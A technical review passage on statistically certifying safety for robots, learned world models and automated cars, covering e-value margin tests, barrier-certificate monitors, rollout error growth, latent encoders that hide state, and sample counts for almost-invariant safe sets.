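However, a robot that re-examines its error estimate ten times a second with an ordinary statistical test becomes more likely to raise a false alarm the longer it runs. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate each time it is used, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred independent tests is over 99%. Repeated tests of one growing record are not independent, but their false alarms also accumulate. Two papers from October 2026 use a type of test that avoids this problem.

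### Betting against a margin

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a filter that starts with a large margin and shrinks it when measurements from the running robot justify a smaller one. After each step, the filter computes the *barrier loss*, the amount by which the measured h falls short of the predicted h. This loss measures the combined effect λε directly, so the filter doesn't need separate estimates of λ and ε. If the loss never exceeds the margin, the robot stays in the safe set.

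For each candidate margin, the filter tests the hypothesis that at every step so far, the loss had at least a 10% chance of exceeding the margin. It keeps a score of the evidence against this hypothesis, starting at 1. It multiplies the score by 1.05 after a step whose loss was within the margin, and by 0.55 after a step whose loss was not. If the hypothesis is true, the average factor is at most 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. The filter certifies the margin when the score reaches 20. This takes 62 steps if the loss never exceeds the margin, and each step that does exceed it must be offset by another 12 or 13 that don't.

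The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 in a game that is not in his favour. If he stops as soon as he has 20, he can't end up with more than 1 on average, so his chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long he plays. The filter can therefore check the score after every step and still have at most a 5% chance of ever certifying a margin for which the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

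The argument doesn't require independent observations, because each bet only has to be unfavourable given everything that happened before it. This matters for a robot because the margin influences its actions, which influence the losses. The filter can also test several candidate margins at once without dividing the 5% among them. A loss within a small margin is also within every larger one, so there is always at least as much evidence for a larger margin as for a smaller one.

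Such a certificate rejects the hypothesis that the risk is at least 10% at every step. This establishes only that the risk was below 10% at some earlier step, and it may have risen since. Trakas and colleagues show this with synthetic share prices and a risk limit of 5%. Their test certifies a margin of 2.3% for daily losses on day 725, but the risk later rises back above the limit.

The filter therefore adds a bound on how much the risk may have increased since the test. This bound depends on how far the robot's state and action have moved from those in the test and how quickly the disturbances can change. The filter uses a certified margin only if the total stays below a second, higher risk limit. It also starts new tests at regular intervals, with error probabilities that add up to a fixed amount. When no certified margin qualifies, it uses a fallback margin, which the engineers must know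 in advance to be larger than any possible loss.

### A corridor and a maze

Trakas and colleagues tested the filter on simulated wheeled robots, one in a corridor with traffic cones and another in a maze. In the corridor, each step displaced the robot by up to 2 cm in a random direction, in addition to the predicted movement. The filter was supposed to keep the risk of exceeding the margin below 30% at every step, with at most a 20% chance of ever failing to do so. The table gives results from 200 runs per method:

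| Margin in the corridor | Mean size, relative to the fallback | Steps that violate the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk ever exceeds 30% | Mean time to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.0% | 100% | 32.4 s |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 17.7% | 100% | 33.1 s |
| Quantile tracking | 30% | 15.2% | 100% | 33.4 s |
| Certified, detailed risk bound | 50% | 9.7% | 0% | 33.9 s |
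| Certified, coarse risk bound | 79% | 2.6% | 0% | 35.1 s |
| Fallback | 100% | 0% | 0% | 35.9 s |

Two existing methods, adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking, raise the margin after a large loss and lower it otherwise. They are designed to reach the right share of exceedances in the long run, so the risk at particular moments can be much higher. The highest risk during a run averaged about 57% for adaptive conformal inference and about 60% for quantile tracking.

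The certified filters never exceeded the 30% limit, but how much they reduced the margin depended on the bound they used for increases in risk. The detailed bound, which accounts for the shapes of nearby obstacles, halved the margin in both environments. With the coarse bound, the mean margin in the maze was still 97% of the fallback margin.

Faster changes in the disturbances can eliminate the gain. When the disturbances could change ten times as fast, another version of the filter used nearly the full fallback margin throughout. When Trakas and colleagues made this version ignore possible increases in risk, its margin fell to about two thirds of the fallback margin, but the risk exceeded the limit at some point in 20% of the corridor runs and 12% of the maze runs.

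A 30% risk per step is also a very weak safety guarantee, because the risk accumulates. The paper bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. With these settings, that bound reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds in the corridor, while an average run takes more than 300 steps. Yet every certified run reached the goal without touching an obstacle.

The excursion formula helps explain this. No loss in the corridor can exceed the fallback margin of 2 cm, and the smallest candidate margin is 0.6 cm, so at most 1.4 cm per step remains uncovered. The filter uses c = 0.25, so h can't fall below −5.6 cm. This limit is certain, but it comes from the 2 cm the engineers knew beforehand, not from the statistical test.

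### Auditing a learned certificate

The betting argument can also be used to withdraw a certificate. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) monitor barriers learned from data. They use a function B for which low values are safe. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. By the gambler's argument, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is then at most the starting value of B. If B starts at 0.05, for example, that probability is at most 5%.

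A function learned from samples may violate the third requirement somewhere, or the robot may change after training. The monitor tests the hypothesis that B does not rise on average. At each step, it multiplies its evidence by 1 plus a stake times the latest rise in B. It sets the stake before each step, based on recent changes in B, and keeps it at zero while B has mostly been falling. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 20.

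The filter of Trakas and colleagues keeps a large margin until the evidence supports a smaller one, whereas this monitor treats the certificate as valid until the evidence contradicts it. If the monitor raises no alarm, the certificate may be valid, or there may not have been enough time for evidence against it to accumulate.

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. For two systems with provably valid barriers, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%, below the permitted 5%. They also tested two invalid barriers, one for an oscillator that received an extra push from step 100 onward and the other a neural network that was wrong from the start. The alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of starting states for the oscillator and 79% for the neural network. For a simpler monitor, which only checks whether B has risen to 20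 times its starting value, the figures were 18% and 24%.

The violations the monitor has to detect can be small. At one state of the oscillator, B is 0.1986 and its expected next value is 0.2032, a rise of about 2%. For the neural network, the evidence typically takes about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and when Cao and colleagues ended the runs after 100 steps, the monitor raised no alarms.

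An alarm doesn't mean harm is imminent, either. With a threshold that starts high and falls during the run, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the oscillator runs, although none of them left the safe set. The push invalidated the proof of safety but was too weak to make the system unsafe. In the other system, 43% of runs left the safe set, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

### A robot arm with injected faults

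Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The three tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. For each task, the researchers trained a barrier on 20 fault-free runs and then kept it fixed. Each barrier used 134 physical coordinates from the simulator, whereas other methods define barriers on a compressed representation of camera images.

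They then introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90° or 180°, or pushing the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints. Without these stops, 83 of the 180 faulty runs were unsafe. With them, the result depended on the alarm threshold:

| Alarm threshold | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs despite stopping |
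|---|---|---|
| Low at first, then rising | 137 | 19 |
| Constant | 131 | 40 |
| High at first, then falling | 63 | 65 |

The rising threshold, which starts low, protects best but has a weaker guarantee against false alarms. The constant threshold limits false alarms to 10% of runs, while the formula for the rising one allows about 27%. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm under any of the three thresholds, but 30 runs are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate.

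Most of the faults the monitor missed caused failures quickly. In some combinations of task and fault, the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had accumulated to detect the fault. A statistical monitor needs repeated observations of a fault, so it can't replace a margin against sudden large errors.

Stopping the arm can also keep it from finishing its task. With a force of 10 newtons on the hand, no arm left its workspace, but the monitor stopped 15 of the 30 runs, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. Cao and colleagues therefore used the recorded movements to correct the commands. With this correction, only one of the 180 faulty runs was unsafe, and the arm completed its task in 101 of them, up from 12.

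### Errors that the robot has not met

These tests use errors recorded in places where the robot has already been. Suppose a delivery robot certifies a small margin on a dry corridor floor and then reaches a wet patch, where its wheels slip. The robot can't tell from its earlier observations how far it will slide. The method of Trakas and colleagues covers this case only if someone has supplied a valid bound on how much the risk can change between the two places. Without a usable bound, the filter must return to its fallback margin, which has to be large enough for the wet floor.

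A filter that works well keeps the robot away from the region near the safety limit, so the robot collects few observations there, even though an unexpected error would do the most harm at the limit. The robot could go closer to learn more, but it would first need a valid margin for that region.

Rare errors take a long time to rule out, even in a familiar place. With the largest stakes the test allows, certifying a risk below 10% per step with 95% confidence takes at least 29 steps without an exceedance. For a risk below one in a million per step, the minimum is about 3 million steps, or 83 hours of driving at ten steps per second. The disturbances must not change appreciably during that time. At these stakes, a single exceedance reduces the evidence to almost nothing.

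## Learned world models: how many predicted steps a certificate can cover

The robots in the previous tests predict one step at a time from a simple formula for their own motion. Nobody can write down such a formula for a robot that acts on camera images, so engineers train a neural network on recordings of actions and their results. Many of these networks are *latent* world models, which predict in a compressed space. An *encoder* turns each image into a *code*, for example a list of 64 numbers, and a *predictor* calculates the next code from the current one and an action. To judge a plan of 20 actions, the planner encodes the current image once and then applies the predictor 20 times, using each predicted code as the input for the next prediction. This chain of predictions is called a *rollout*.

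A certificate for the plan has to bound the error at every step of the rollout. Engineers usually know only the predictor's average one-step error on recorded data, not how fast the error grows along the rollout. In addition, safety depends on the physical state, and the latent code may leave out part of it.

### Accurate for one step, wrong after a hundred

*Beyond Myopic World Models* compares step-by-step and direct prediction on a simulated walking humanoid. One model is recurrent, meaning that it works through the actions one after another. The researchers trained it once on stretches of up to 3 steps and once on stretches of up to 100. The other model reads the whole sequence of actions and predicts the final state directly. These are the mean squared errors of the final state, in normalised units:

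| Predicted steps | Recurrent, trained on up to 3 steps | Recurrent, trained on up to 100 steps | Direct, trained on up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The model that is most accurate at one step is the least accurate from 16 steps on. The two recurrent models differ only in their training, so most of the improvement comes from training on long stretches and little from predicting the end directly.

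Training on short stretches treats all one-step errors alike, even though some affect the final state far more than others. If the amplification factor L is 1.1, an error in the first of 100 steps affects the final state about 12,500 times as much as the same error in the last step. The predictor is also trained on real states, but in a rollout it receives its own slightly wrong outputs, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

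The error's growth rate also depends on the actions. Another model in the comparison, a learned simulator with built-in laws of motion, predicts the motion of a one-legged hopping robot. With random actions, its error in raw units is 0.01 after one step and 0.42 after 100, about the same as that of direct prediction. With a trained controller's actions, its error rises from 0.05 to 30, and by 200 steps the rollout has broken down numerically. Direct prediction with the controller's actions has an error of 0.27 after 100 steps and 2.7 after 200, which is beyond its training horizon. For a running robot with random actions, however, the simulator is more accurate than direct prediction at 200 steps.

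None of these figures bounds the error, because a mean squared error can be small while a few predictions are badly wrong. A direct prediction of step 100 also doesn't show whether the system crosses a safety limit at step 50. The planner can query the model for each step separately, but then a certificate needs an error bound for each one, and the separate predictions may not form a path the system could follow.

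### Measuring the amplification

*Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* tests whether training can produce a predictor that contracts, so that a long rollout can remain accurate. The training objective penalizes differences between the rollout and the codes of the real future at six horizons from 1 to 20 steps. To measure amplification, the researchers roll 240 random pairs of codes forward 20 steps and divide each pair's final distance by its initial distance. They report the 95th percentile of these ratios, so 5% of the pairs spread apart by more than the reported figure.

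On Moving-MNIST, a dataset of videos of drifting handwritten digits, a penalty weight of 0.8 reduced this 20-step factor from 4.96 to 1.01, averaged over six training runs. The prediction error after 20 steps fell from 0.365 to 0.177, but it was already that low at a weight of 0.2. Four of the six runs had a factor below 1, but none of the runs with a weight of 0.6 or 1.0 did, so the result is more likely to be chance variation around 1 than reliable contraction.

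In the other domains, no run with the penalty got below 1:

| Domain | 20-step factor without the penalty | With the penalty (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving digits | 4.96 | 1.01 (0.8) |
| Swinging pendulum | 2.51 | 1.74 (0.8) |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 2.96 | 3.17 (0.8) |
| Videos of people moving | 3.32 | 1.54 (1.2) |

For the cart-pole, the prediction error fell although the factor did not. A smaller factor did not improve control either. On the pendulum, a planner that looked 10 steps ahead averaged −713 without the penalty and −756 with it, where higher scores are better.

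Even a factor below 1 would not prove that errors shrink, partly because most random pairs are far apart, whereas a prediction error starts out small. Consider the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Small differences double at every step and grow about a million times larger in 20 steps, so an error of one ten-millionth grows to about 0.1. Two random numbers, however, are on average a third apart both before and after the 20 steps, and the 95th percentile of the ratio of their final distance to their initial distance is only about 13.

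### Codes that mislead a planner

Even an accurate rollout can lead to a bad plan. A planner with a latent model typically chooses the actions whose predicted final code is closest to the code of the goal. If the goal is just behind a wall, its code may be close to the robot's current code, even though the robot needs many steps to get around the wall.

In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) test a correction for this problem on LeWorldModel, a compact latent model used to plan from images. They train it to predict several steps ahead and add a small network that estimates whether one code can be reached from another within a given number of steps. The network learns from recorded trajectories. If one state appeared 12 steps after another, the pair is labelled reachable within 15 steps but not within 5. A "not reachable" label can be wrong if there is a shorter route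 that no recording contains.

The largest gain was on a navigation task called Wall. The original model, given extra training for a fair comparison, reached the goal in 52.8% of trials. Training on several steps raised this to 69.6%, the reachability estimate alone to 60.0%, and both together to 74.8%. In the main comparison, the corrected model reached the goal in 83.6% of trials. The gains were smaller on three other tasks, and on a fifth, pushing a T-shaped block, success was 0.4 percentage points lower.

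A safety margin in code space, like the planner's distance to the goal, does not correspond to a fixed physical distance. A distance of 0.1 between two codes might correspond to a millimetre in one part of a room and to the thickness of a wall in another. An error bound on codes therefore guarantees safety only if there is also a bound on how much physical safety can differ between states with similar or identical codes.

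### When no margin is large enough

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system in which different physical states share a code. No certificate based on the code can exist for this system, however accurate the model is.

A simplified version has a state with two parts, p and q, and an encoder that keeps only p. The system is safe while h = 1 − p − q is at least 0. The controller receives only the code and leaves p at 0, while q doubles every second. If q starts at 0, h stays at 1 forever. If q starts at 0.01, q reaches 1.28 after seven seconds and h falls to −0.28. The code stays at 0 in both cases. The latent model correctly predicts that the code will not change, so the model error is zero.

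A certificate calculated from the code must have the same value in both cases. Subtracting a fixed margin, however large, doesn't help, because h eventually falls below every fixed number. A monitor that keeps the whole history of codes and actions can't detect the danger either, because the two histories are identical. More data for the predictor wouldn't help, since only a different encoder or another sensor could reveal q.

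A shared code alone is not enough for this result. It also requires that q never affects the code, that q grows without limit, and that safety keeps falling as q grows:

- If q influences how p moves, an observer can work out q from the changes in p. When the influence is weak, this amplifies measurement errors. At a strength of 0.01, an error in the measured speed of p becomes an error 100 times as large in q.
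- If q shrinks by itself, it stays within a limited range, and a finite margin covers that range.
- If q can reduce h by at most 0.5, however large it becomes, a margin of 0.5 is enough.

Mootz and colleagues also give a physical example, a pole balanced on a cart that must stay on a track extending 2 metres to either side. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed. Two simulated runs start with the same pole tilt but different cart positions and speeds. The codes are identical throughout, yet one cart runs off the track after 1.8 seconds and the other runs off the opposite end after 9 seconds. A steady drift in the cart's hidden position is enough to cause this, without exponential growth.

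### Two margins that suffice together

Mootz and colleagues prove that, when the hidden part stays within limits, true safety can fall below zero by at most the sum of two margins. The first covers the latent model's error and has the same form as the excursion bound for robot filters. The second, the *fiber defect*, is the largest amount by which the true safety of any reachable state with the same code can fall below that of a chosen reference state. The certificate must not overstate the reference state's safety. If the code completely determines safety, the defect is zero and only the model error needs a margin.

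They illustrate the defect with a system whose code stays at 0.5 and whose certificate always reads 0.5. True safety is 0.5 minus half the hidden quantity. That quantity starts at 0.8 or less and moves toward 0.5/a, where a is the rate at which it settles:

| Settling rate a | Largest hidden value | Certificate reading | Lowest true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
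| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | no limit | 0.5 | no limit |

The latent model is exact in every row, so the difference between the last two columns comes entirely from information the encoder dropped. To turn the bound into a guarantee, the engineer subtracts both margins from the certificate and rechecks that the controller can enforce the stricter limit.

For linear systems, a theorem separates the two situations almost exactly. Under some technical conditions, a finite margin exists if safety doesn't depend on any hidden direction that grows, and no certificate exists if it does. An engineer can check which case applies with linear algebra before training a controller. The theorem doesn't cover hidden directions that neither grow nor shrink, such as the position of the cart, so these need a separate check.

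Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 small encoders for the pole and cart, each compressing four numbers to two. For half of them, the training objective also required that the cart's position be recoverable from the code. This reduced the average error in that position from 13.9 to 0.6 centimetres. But the latent model's average error was higher for these encoders (1.29) than for the plain ones (0.96), so anyone choosing by prediction accuracy would probably have chosen a plain encoder.

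The fiber defect separated the two groups completely. Its median was 0.80 for the plain encoders and 0.03 for the others, on a scale where safety is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at its ends. After subtracting both margins, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra requirement still had some certified part of the track, and none of the 29 plain encoders did. (One plain encoder had let the cart leave the track and was not in the comparison. In its failed run, the cart reached the end while the certificate still read 0.26.)

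All 59 other controllers kept the cart on the track, so the encoders differed in what one could certify about them rather than in how they behaved. The margins are estimated from sampled states and can be too small, and Mootz and colleagues don't claim to have certified any encoder. Their encoders also received the exact physical state as input. A camera image may not contain the cart's speed, and then no training requirement can make the encoder preserve it.

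### A certified prediction horizon

If the code does contain everything relevant, the remaining problem is how many steps a rollout stays accurate. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) proposes a "predictability certificate" for determining this in models with built-in symmetry. The certificate covers the situations to which a prediction carries over, the number of steps, and the accuracy over those steps.

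A robot pushing a block across a table illustrates the symmetry part. If someone rotates the whole scene and the robot's push by 90°, the outcome rotates too. A network can be built so that its predictions rotate exactly with its inputs. Wang proves that the prediction error is then the same in every rotated scene, provided that the encoder and the predictor both respect the symmetry, the symmetry operations preserve distances between codes, and the real world has the symmetry as well. The last condition fails if the table slopes.

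Checking a few basic operations is enough to cover all their combinations. In one test, on a system with six independent switches, Wang trained a symmetric model on 7 of the 64 possible actions (the six single flips and doing nothing), and its predictions were correct to machine precision for all 64. An unconstrained network with the same training had an error of about 0.00002 on the actions it had seen and 0.59 when all six switches flipped. But the certificate guarantees only that the error is equal across configurations, not that it is small. In another test, the symmetric model's error was 0.26 in all of them.

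For the number of steps, Wang derives the same three regimes as in the error recursion: bounded, linear and exponential growth. He also gives a horizon that one can calculate from the learned model alone. In its simplest form, an initial error e stays below a tolerance τ for

log(τ/e) / log(L) steps

where L is greater than 1 and bounds the growth of small differences in the model. For e = 0.001, τ = 0.1 and L = 1.1, this gives 48 steps. Halving the initial error adds only about 7.

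This formula covers the growth of an initial error within the model and treats that growth as linear. It doesn't include the new error that the model makes at each step. If each step adds 0.001 of error, the error recursion allows only 24 steps instead of 48. And if the learned model contracts where the real system doesn't, the calculated horizon is far too long. Wang acknowledges that statistical error bars don't reveal this, because a consistently wrong model can produce a growth rate that is precise but wrong.

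The tests compare the growth rates and horizons read off the models with what actually happened:

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with 3 variables | growth rate within 1–8% of the true one |
| Lorenz-96, a chaotic system with 40 variables, symmetric model | nearly all growth rates recovered (R² of 0.98–0.99) |
| Lorenz-96, unconstrained model | fastest growth rate about 3.4 times too high |
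| TD-MPC2, publicly released control models | ratio of the two horizons between 0.94 and 1.02 where the model expands |
| PushT, pushing a T-shaped block | horizon not predicted (R² of 0.02) |

The TD-MPC2 models have no built-in symmetry, so Wang calls their horizons "candidates" and checks them against separate rollouts. The method gives no horizon where the model contracts. It fails on PushT because small differences there neither grow nor shrink much on average, so the formula divides by a logarithm close to zero.

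An overestimated growth rate makes the horizon too short, which Wang shows is harmful when measurements are limited. In a test on Lorenz-96, an agent could observe the true state only a fixed number of times and had to forecast in between. With the unconstrained model's growth rate, it observed about three times too often, used up its observations early, and exceeded the tolerated error in 63% of the steps. With the symmetric model's rate, it exceeded the tolerated error in only 10% of the steps, although both schedules used the same forecasts.

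A follow-up paper, *Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks* (Wang, 2026), uses the horizon as a deadline by which the agent must observe again. It concludes that growth rates alone overestimate how long a learned model's predictions stay valid. Its guarantee rests on a limit, calibrated on data, on how far actual rollouts drift. This limit also accounts for the new errors that the formula leaves out.

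### A worst-case factor or a measured one

Proving a horizon for every possible state requires an L that holds everywhere. For a neural network, the simplest such L is the product of the largest stretching factors of its layers. Three layers that each stretch differences by at most 3 give L = 27, even if no input is stretched by the maximum in all three. If each step adds a new error of 0.001 and the tolerance is 0.1, a certificate with L = 27 covers 2 steps. After 4 steps it allows an error of about 20, a bound that is true but *vacuous*, meaning that it excludes nothing.

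Along the trajectories that the system visits, the factor may be only 1.05, and the same calculation then gives 36 steps. But this factor is measured only on those trajectories, and a different one can have a much larger factor. For example, balls that roll toward the edge of a wedge go either left or right. If all recorded balls passed on the left, their paths may even have converged, giving a measured factor L below 1. But two balls that arrive a millimetre apart on either side of the edge end up far from each other.

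The number of steps a certificate can cover also depends on the direction of the error. In one of the TD-MPC2 models, Wang's median estimate is that an error in the most sensitive direction acts as if it had started about 21 times larger over 120-step windows, or 49 times larger over 200-step windows. At L = 1.1, a factor of 21 would remove 32 of the 48 steps in the earlier example. The measured horizons were close to those calculated without this correction, so typical errors aren't in the most sensitive direction, but a worst-case certificate still has to allow for one that is.

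In 2018, Torsten Koller and colleagues developed a method for systems that explore while they learn. They predicted the system's behavior with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives each prediction an uncertainty, small near recorded data and larger elsewhere. They surrounded each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. Each new ellipsoid had to cover everything that could follow from any state in the last one, plus the new uncertainty. As in other predictive controllers, a plan was acceptable only if the ellipsoids respected the limits and the last one lay in a terminal set. The usable horizon ends when the ellipsoids can no longer meet these conditions. The probability depends on assumptions about how smoothly the unknown system behaves.

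Covering the whole state space can also turn measured factors into a proof. Wang describes checking the growth condition on a grid of states, then adding the most it can change between grid points. This works for systems with two or three variables, but with 10 grid points per dimension, a code of 64 numbers would need 10⁶⁴ checks.

For larger models, only a statistical guarantee on whole rollouts remains. If 100 independent test rollouts all stay within an error limit, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of further rollouts of the same kind will exceed it. The plans that a planner selects are not of the same kind, so this guarantee does not cover them. In the timing tests of Li and colleagues, the planner compares 1,024 candidate plans at a time. If 3% of them had large errors, that would be about 30 plans, and the planner would be most likely to select those whose errors make them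 look better than they are. The test rollouts therefore have to include plans that the planner has chosen, and engineers have to repeat the test when they change the planner or its goals.

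## Automated driving: safe sets certified from sampled transitions

An automated car is hard to certify by calculation because outsiders usually don't know its braking rules and the drivers around it follow no formula. But testers can put the car into a traffic situation in a simulator and see where it is one step later. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, build certificates from such observations. They treat the car as a black box and choose a set of traffic situations. If enough transitions start in the set and none ends outside it, they conclude with a stated confidence that the set is almost invariant, meaning that exits are rare.

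### How many transitions are enough

Let p be the probability that a transition from the set ends outside it. (The driving papers call this ε, which here remains the model error.) If p is larger than 0.001, a single transition stays inside with a probability below 0.999, and N independent transitions all stay inside with a probability below 0.999ᴺ. For 99.9% confidence, that probability may be at most 0.001, so

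N ≥ ln 0.001 / ln 0.999 ≈ 6,904.3

After 6,905 transitions without an exit, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at most 0.001. For 99% confidence, 4,603 transitions are enough. Lowering the bound on p tenfold requires about ten times as many transitions, so showing that p is at most 0.0001 with 99.9% confidence takes 69,075.

This formula contains neither the amplification factor L nor the number of variables. By contrast, visiting every cell of a grid with ten cells per variable takes 1,000 runs for three variables and 10¹³ for thirteen.

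The certificate also allows frequent exits from the set. At ten transitions per second, a car with p = 0.001 would leave it about every 100 seconds. The car would produce 6,905 transitions in less than 12 minutes, but these wouldn't be independent, because traffic hardly changes in a tenth of a second. Weng and colleagues therefore assume a simulator that can start every run from a freshly drawn state.

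### Following a car that brakes

The simplest test has three variables: the speeds of two cars in the same lane and the gap between them. The testers control the car in front, which can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 5 m/s². They compare two drivers for the car behind. One always brakes at 10 m/s² until the car stops. The other uses a standard car-following formula and brakes at no more than 4.67 m/s².

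The search for a safe set starts with a grid over all permitted situations. When a run ends with too small a gap, the search removes that run's starting point and the grid points linked to it by earlier runs. It refines the grid as it goes and stops when enough consecutive runs have left the set unchanged, which means 2,302 runs for p = 0.001 at the 90% confidence used here. The hard-braking driver's set was about 35% larger than the other driver's.

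Testers can save runs by making the front car brake as hard as possible every time, because a following car that copes with this will also cope with gentler manoeuvres. With random manoeuvres, the search needed five times as many samples for the same result.

Weng and colleagues also tested a cautious and an aggressive version of the built-in driver of Carla, a detailed driving simulator, at speeds of up to 16 m/s. They certified p ≤ 0.01 at 90% confidence. The cautious version's safe set contained the aggressive version's.

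In another test, the tested car drives between two others. The hard-braking driver's safe set is about 9% larger than the formula driver's with respect to the car in front, but about 15% smaller with respect to the car behind, which may run into it. The car behind always brakes at 3 m/s² or more. If it could accelerate, the other two cars could crush the middle one, and no safe set would exist.

These certificates are coarse, since the runs in the two-car tests start from grid points that each stand for all states within 1 metre and 1 m/s. The stated confidence is also doubtful, because the search tests one candidate set after another and accepts the first that passes. A candidate with p just above 0.001 has almost a 10% chance of passing, so the chance of accepting some bad candidate can be higher than 10%. Testing the final set again with fresh runs would solve this second problem.

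### An average over states or a bound for every state

In the scenario tests, p is an average over the states in the set, weighted by how often the sampler draws them. A companion paper by Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric*, defines almost-invariance more strictly, with p bounding the probability of leaving the set from each state.

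Under the strict definition, the chances of staying inside multiply from step to step, so the car survives N steps with a probability of at least

(1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is about 37%. After 5,000 steps it is below 1%.

The average definition gives no such bound, as with the interval that emptied after two steps. If a system moves through 1,000 cells in turn and leaves the set from the last one, a sampler that draws all cells equally often gives p = 0.001. But every trajectory leaves within 1,000 steps, so the probability of staying in the set longer is zero instead of the 37% implied by a 0.001 chance of leaving at each step.

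Clean transitions from randomly drawn states establish only the average version of the property. Testers would need at least 6,905 clean runs from each of the 1,000 cells, or about 6.9 million in total, to establish the strict version. A car has infinitely many possible states, so they would also need a limit on how much the exit probability can differ between neighbouring states. The companion paper nevertheless derives the strict property from the simple count, and its abstract refers to the probability of remaining in the safe domain "indefinitely". Even the strict property wouldn't justify that word, since (1 − p)ᴺ goes to zero as N grows.

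The average gives a weaker bound, N·p, on the probability that the car leaves the safe set within N steps, if the sampled states follow the same distribution as the states the car encounters and that distribution doesn't change over time.

### Sets drawn around recorded traffic

Recorded traffic may come close to this condition. The companion paper takes recordings as they are, without restarting anything, and draws a close-fitting boundary around all states that didn't lead to a collision. It then counts the transitions that stay inside. These are the results for following another vehicle, at a nominal 99.9% confidence:

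| Traffic | Driver | Bound on p | Share of permitted states in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| German motorways | people in cars | 0.000057 | 58% |
| German motorways | people in trucks | 0.00030 | 44% |
| Simulated everyday traffic | short distance, strong brakes | 0.000077 | 26% |
| Simulated everyday traffic | long distance, weak brakes | 0.000051 | 33% |
| Emergency-braking tests | short distance, strong brakes | 0.0013 | 20% |
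| Emergency-braking tests | long distance, weak brakes | 0.00049 | 6% |

The bound for motorway cars corresponds to about 120,000 transitions over 3,276 kilometres, or roughly one transition per second. If motorway traffic stays the same, the probability of a car leaving the set within an hour is at most N·p, or 21%. This bound reaches 100% after about five hours for cars and within an hour for trucks. Leaving the set means that the vehicle has entered a situation outside the boundary drawn around the recordings, not that it has had an accident.

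Weng and colleagues compare p with an older measure, which infers a failure rate from the distance driven without a failure. For the motorway cars that rate is 0.0034 per mile. The value of p is much smaller because it is a rate per transition, and there are about 59 transitions per mile. Both numbers come from the same formula, applied once to 2,036 miles and once to 120,000 transitions, so they express the same failure rate in different units. Weng and colleagues instead attribute the difference to their more precise description of the traffic situation.

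The method also handles more complicated traffic. When the state includes the nearest vehicles in six directions, it has 13 variables, and the bounds are 0.0004 for cars and 0.0012 for trucks. The values in the published table are 10,000 times smaller, which would require a transition every 3 millimetres. For Waymo's self-driving cars among vehicles and pedestrians, the bound is 0.00089, with 17 variables and 41 kilometres of data. The safe set covers less than 1% of the permitted states.

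Using the same recordings to define the set and to test it is a more serious problem. Suppose the next state is a random point on a circle, whatever the current state is, and we join the recorded points to form a polygon. Every recorded transition goes from corner to corner, so we count no exits. But a new point on the circle lies outside the polygon, so the true p is 1. Real traffic is less extreme. A simple remedy is to draw the boundary from half of the recordings and count transitions in the other half.

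Three of the six records in the table contain collisions: the weak-braking driver's record in everyday traffic and both drivers' records in the emergency tests. For these, the paper averages the bound over all possible orders of the transitions, but this average is not itself a 99.9% bound.

### Reaching a set that the system never leaves

The survival bound decays because every step multiplies it by 1 − p. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, limit the number of steps that contribute this factor. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence.) They look inside the safety limits for a smaller robust invariant set, which no permitted disturbance can make the system leave. If the system reaches this inner set within K steps, it is safe forever with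 probability at least (1 − p)ᴷ.

The method needs a correct formula for the system and a bound on the disturbances, but not their distribution. The formula and the bound determine the inner set. To show that the system reaches this set, the computer searches for a function h that is positive only within the safety limits and grows by a fixed factor at each step until the system arrives. If h grows by 20% per step and can't exceed 1, a system that starts at h = 0.5 must arrive within four steps.

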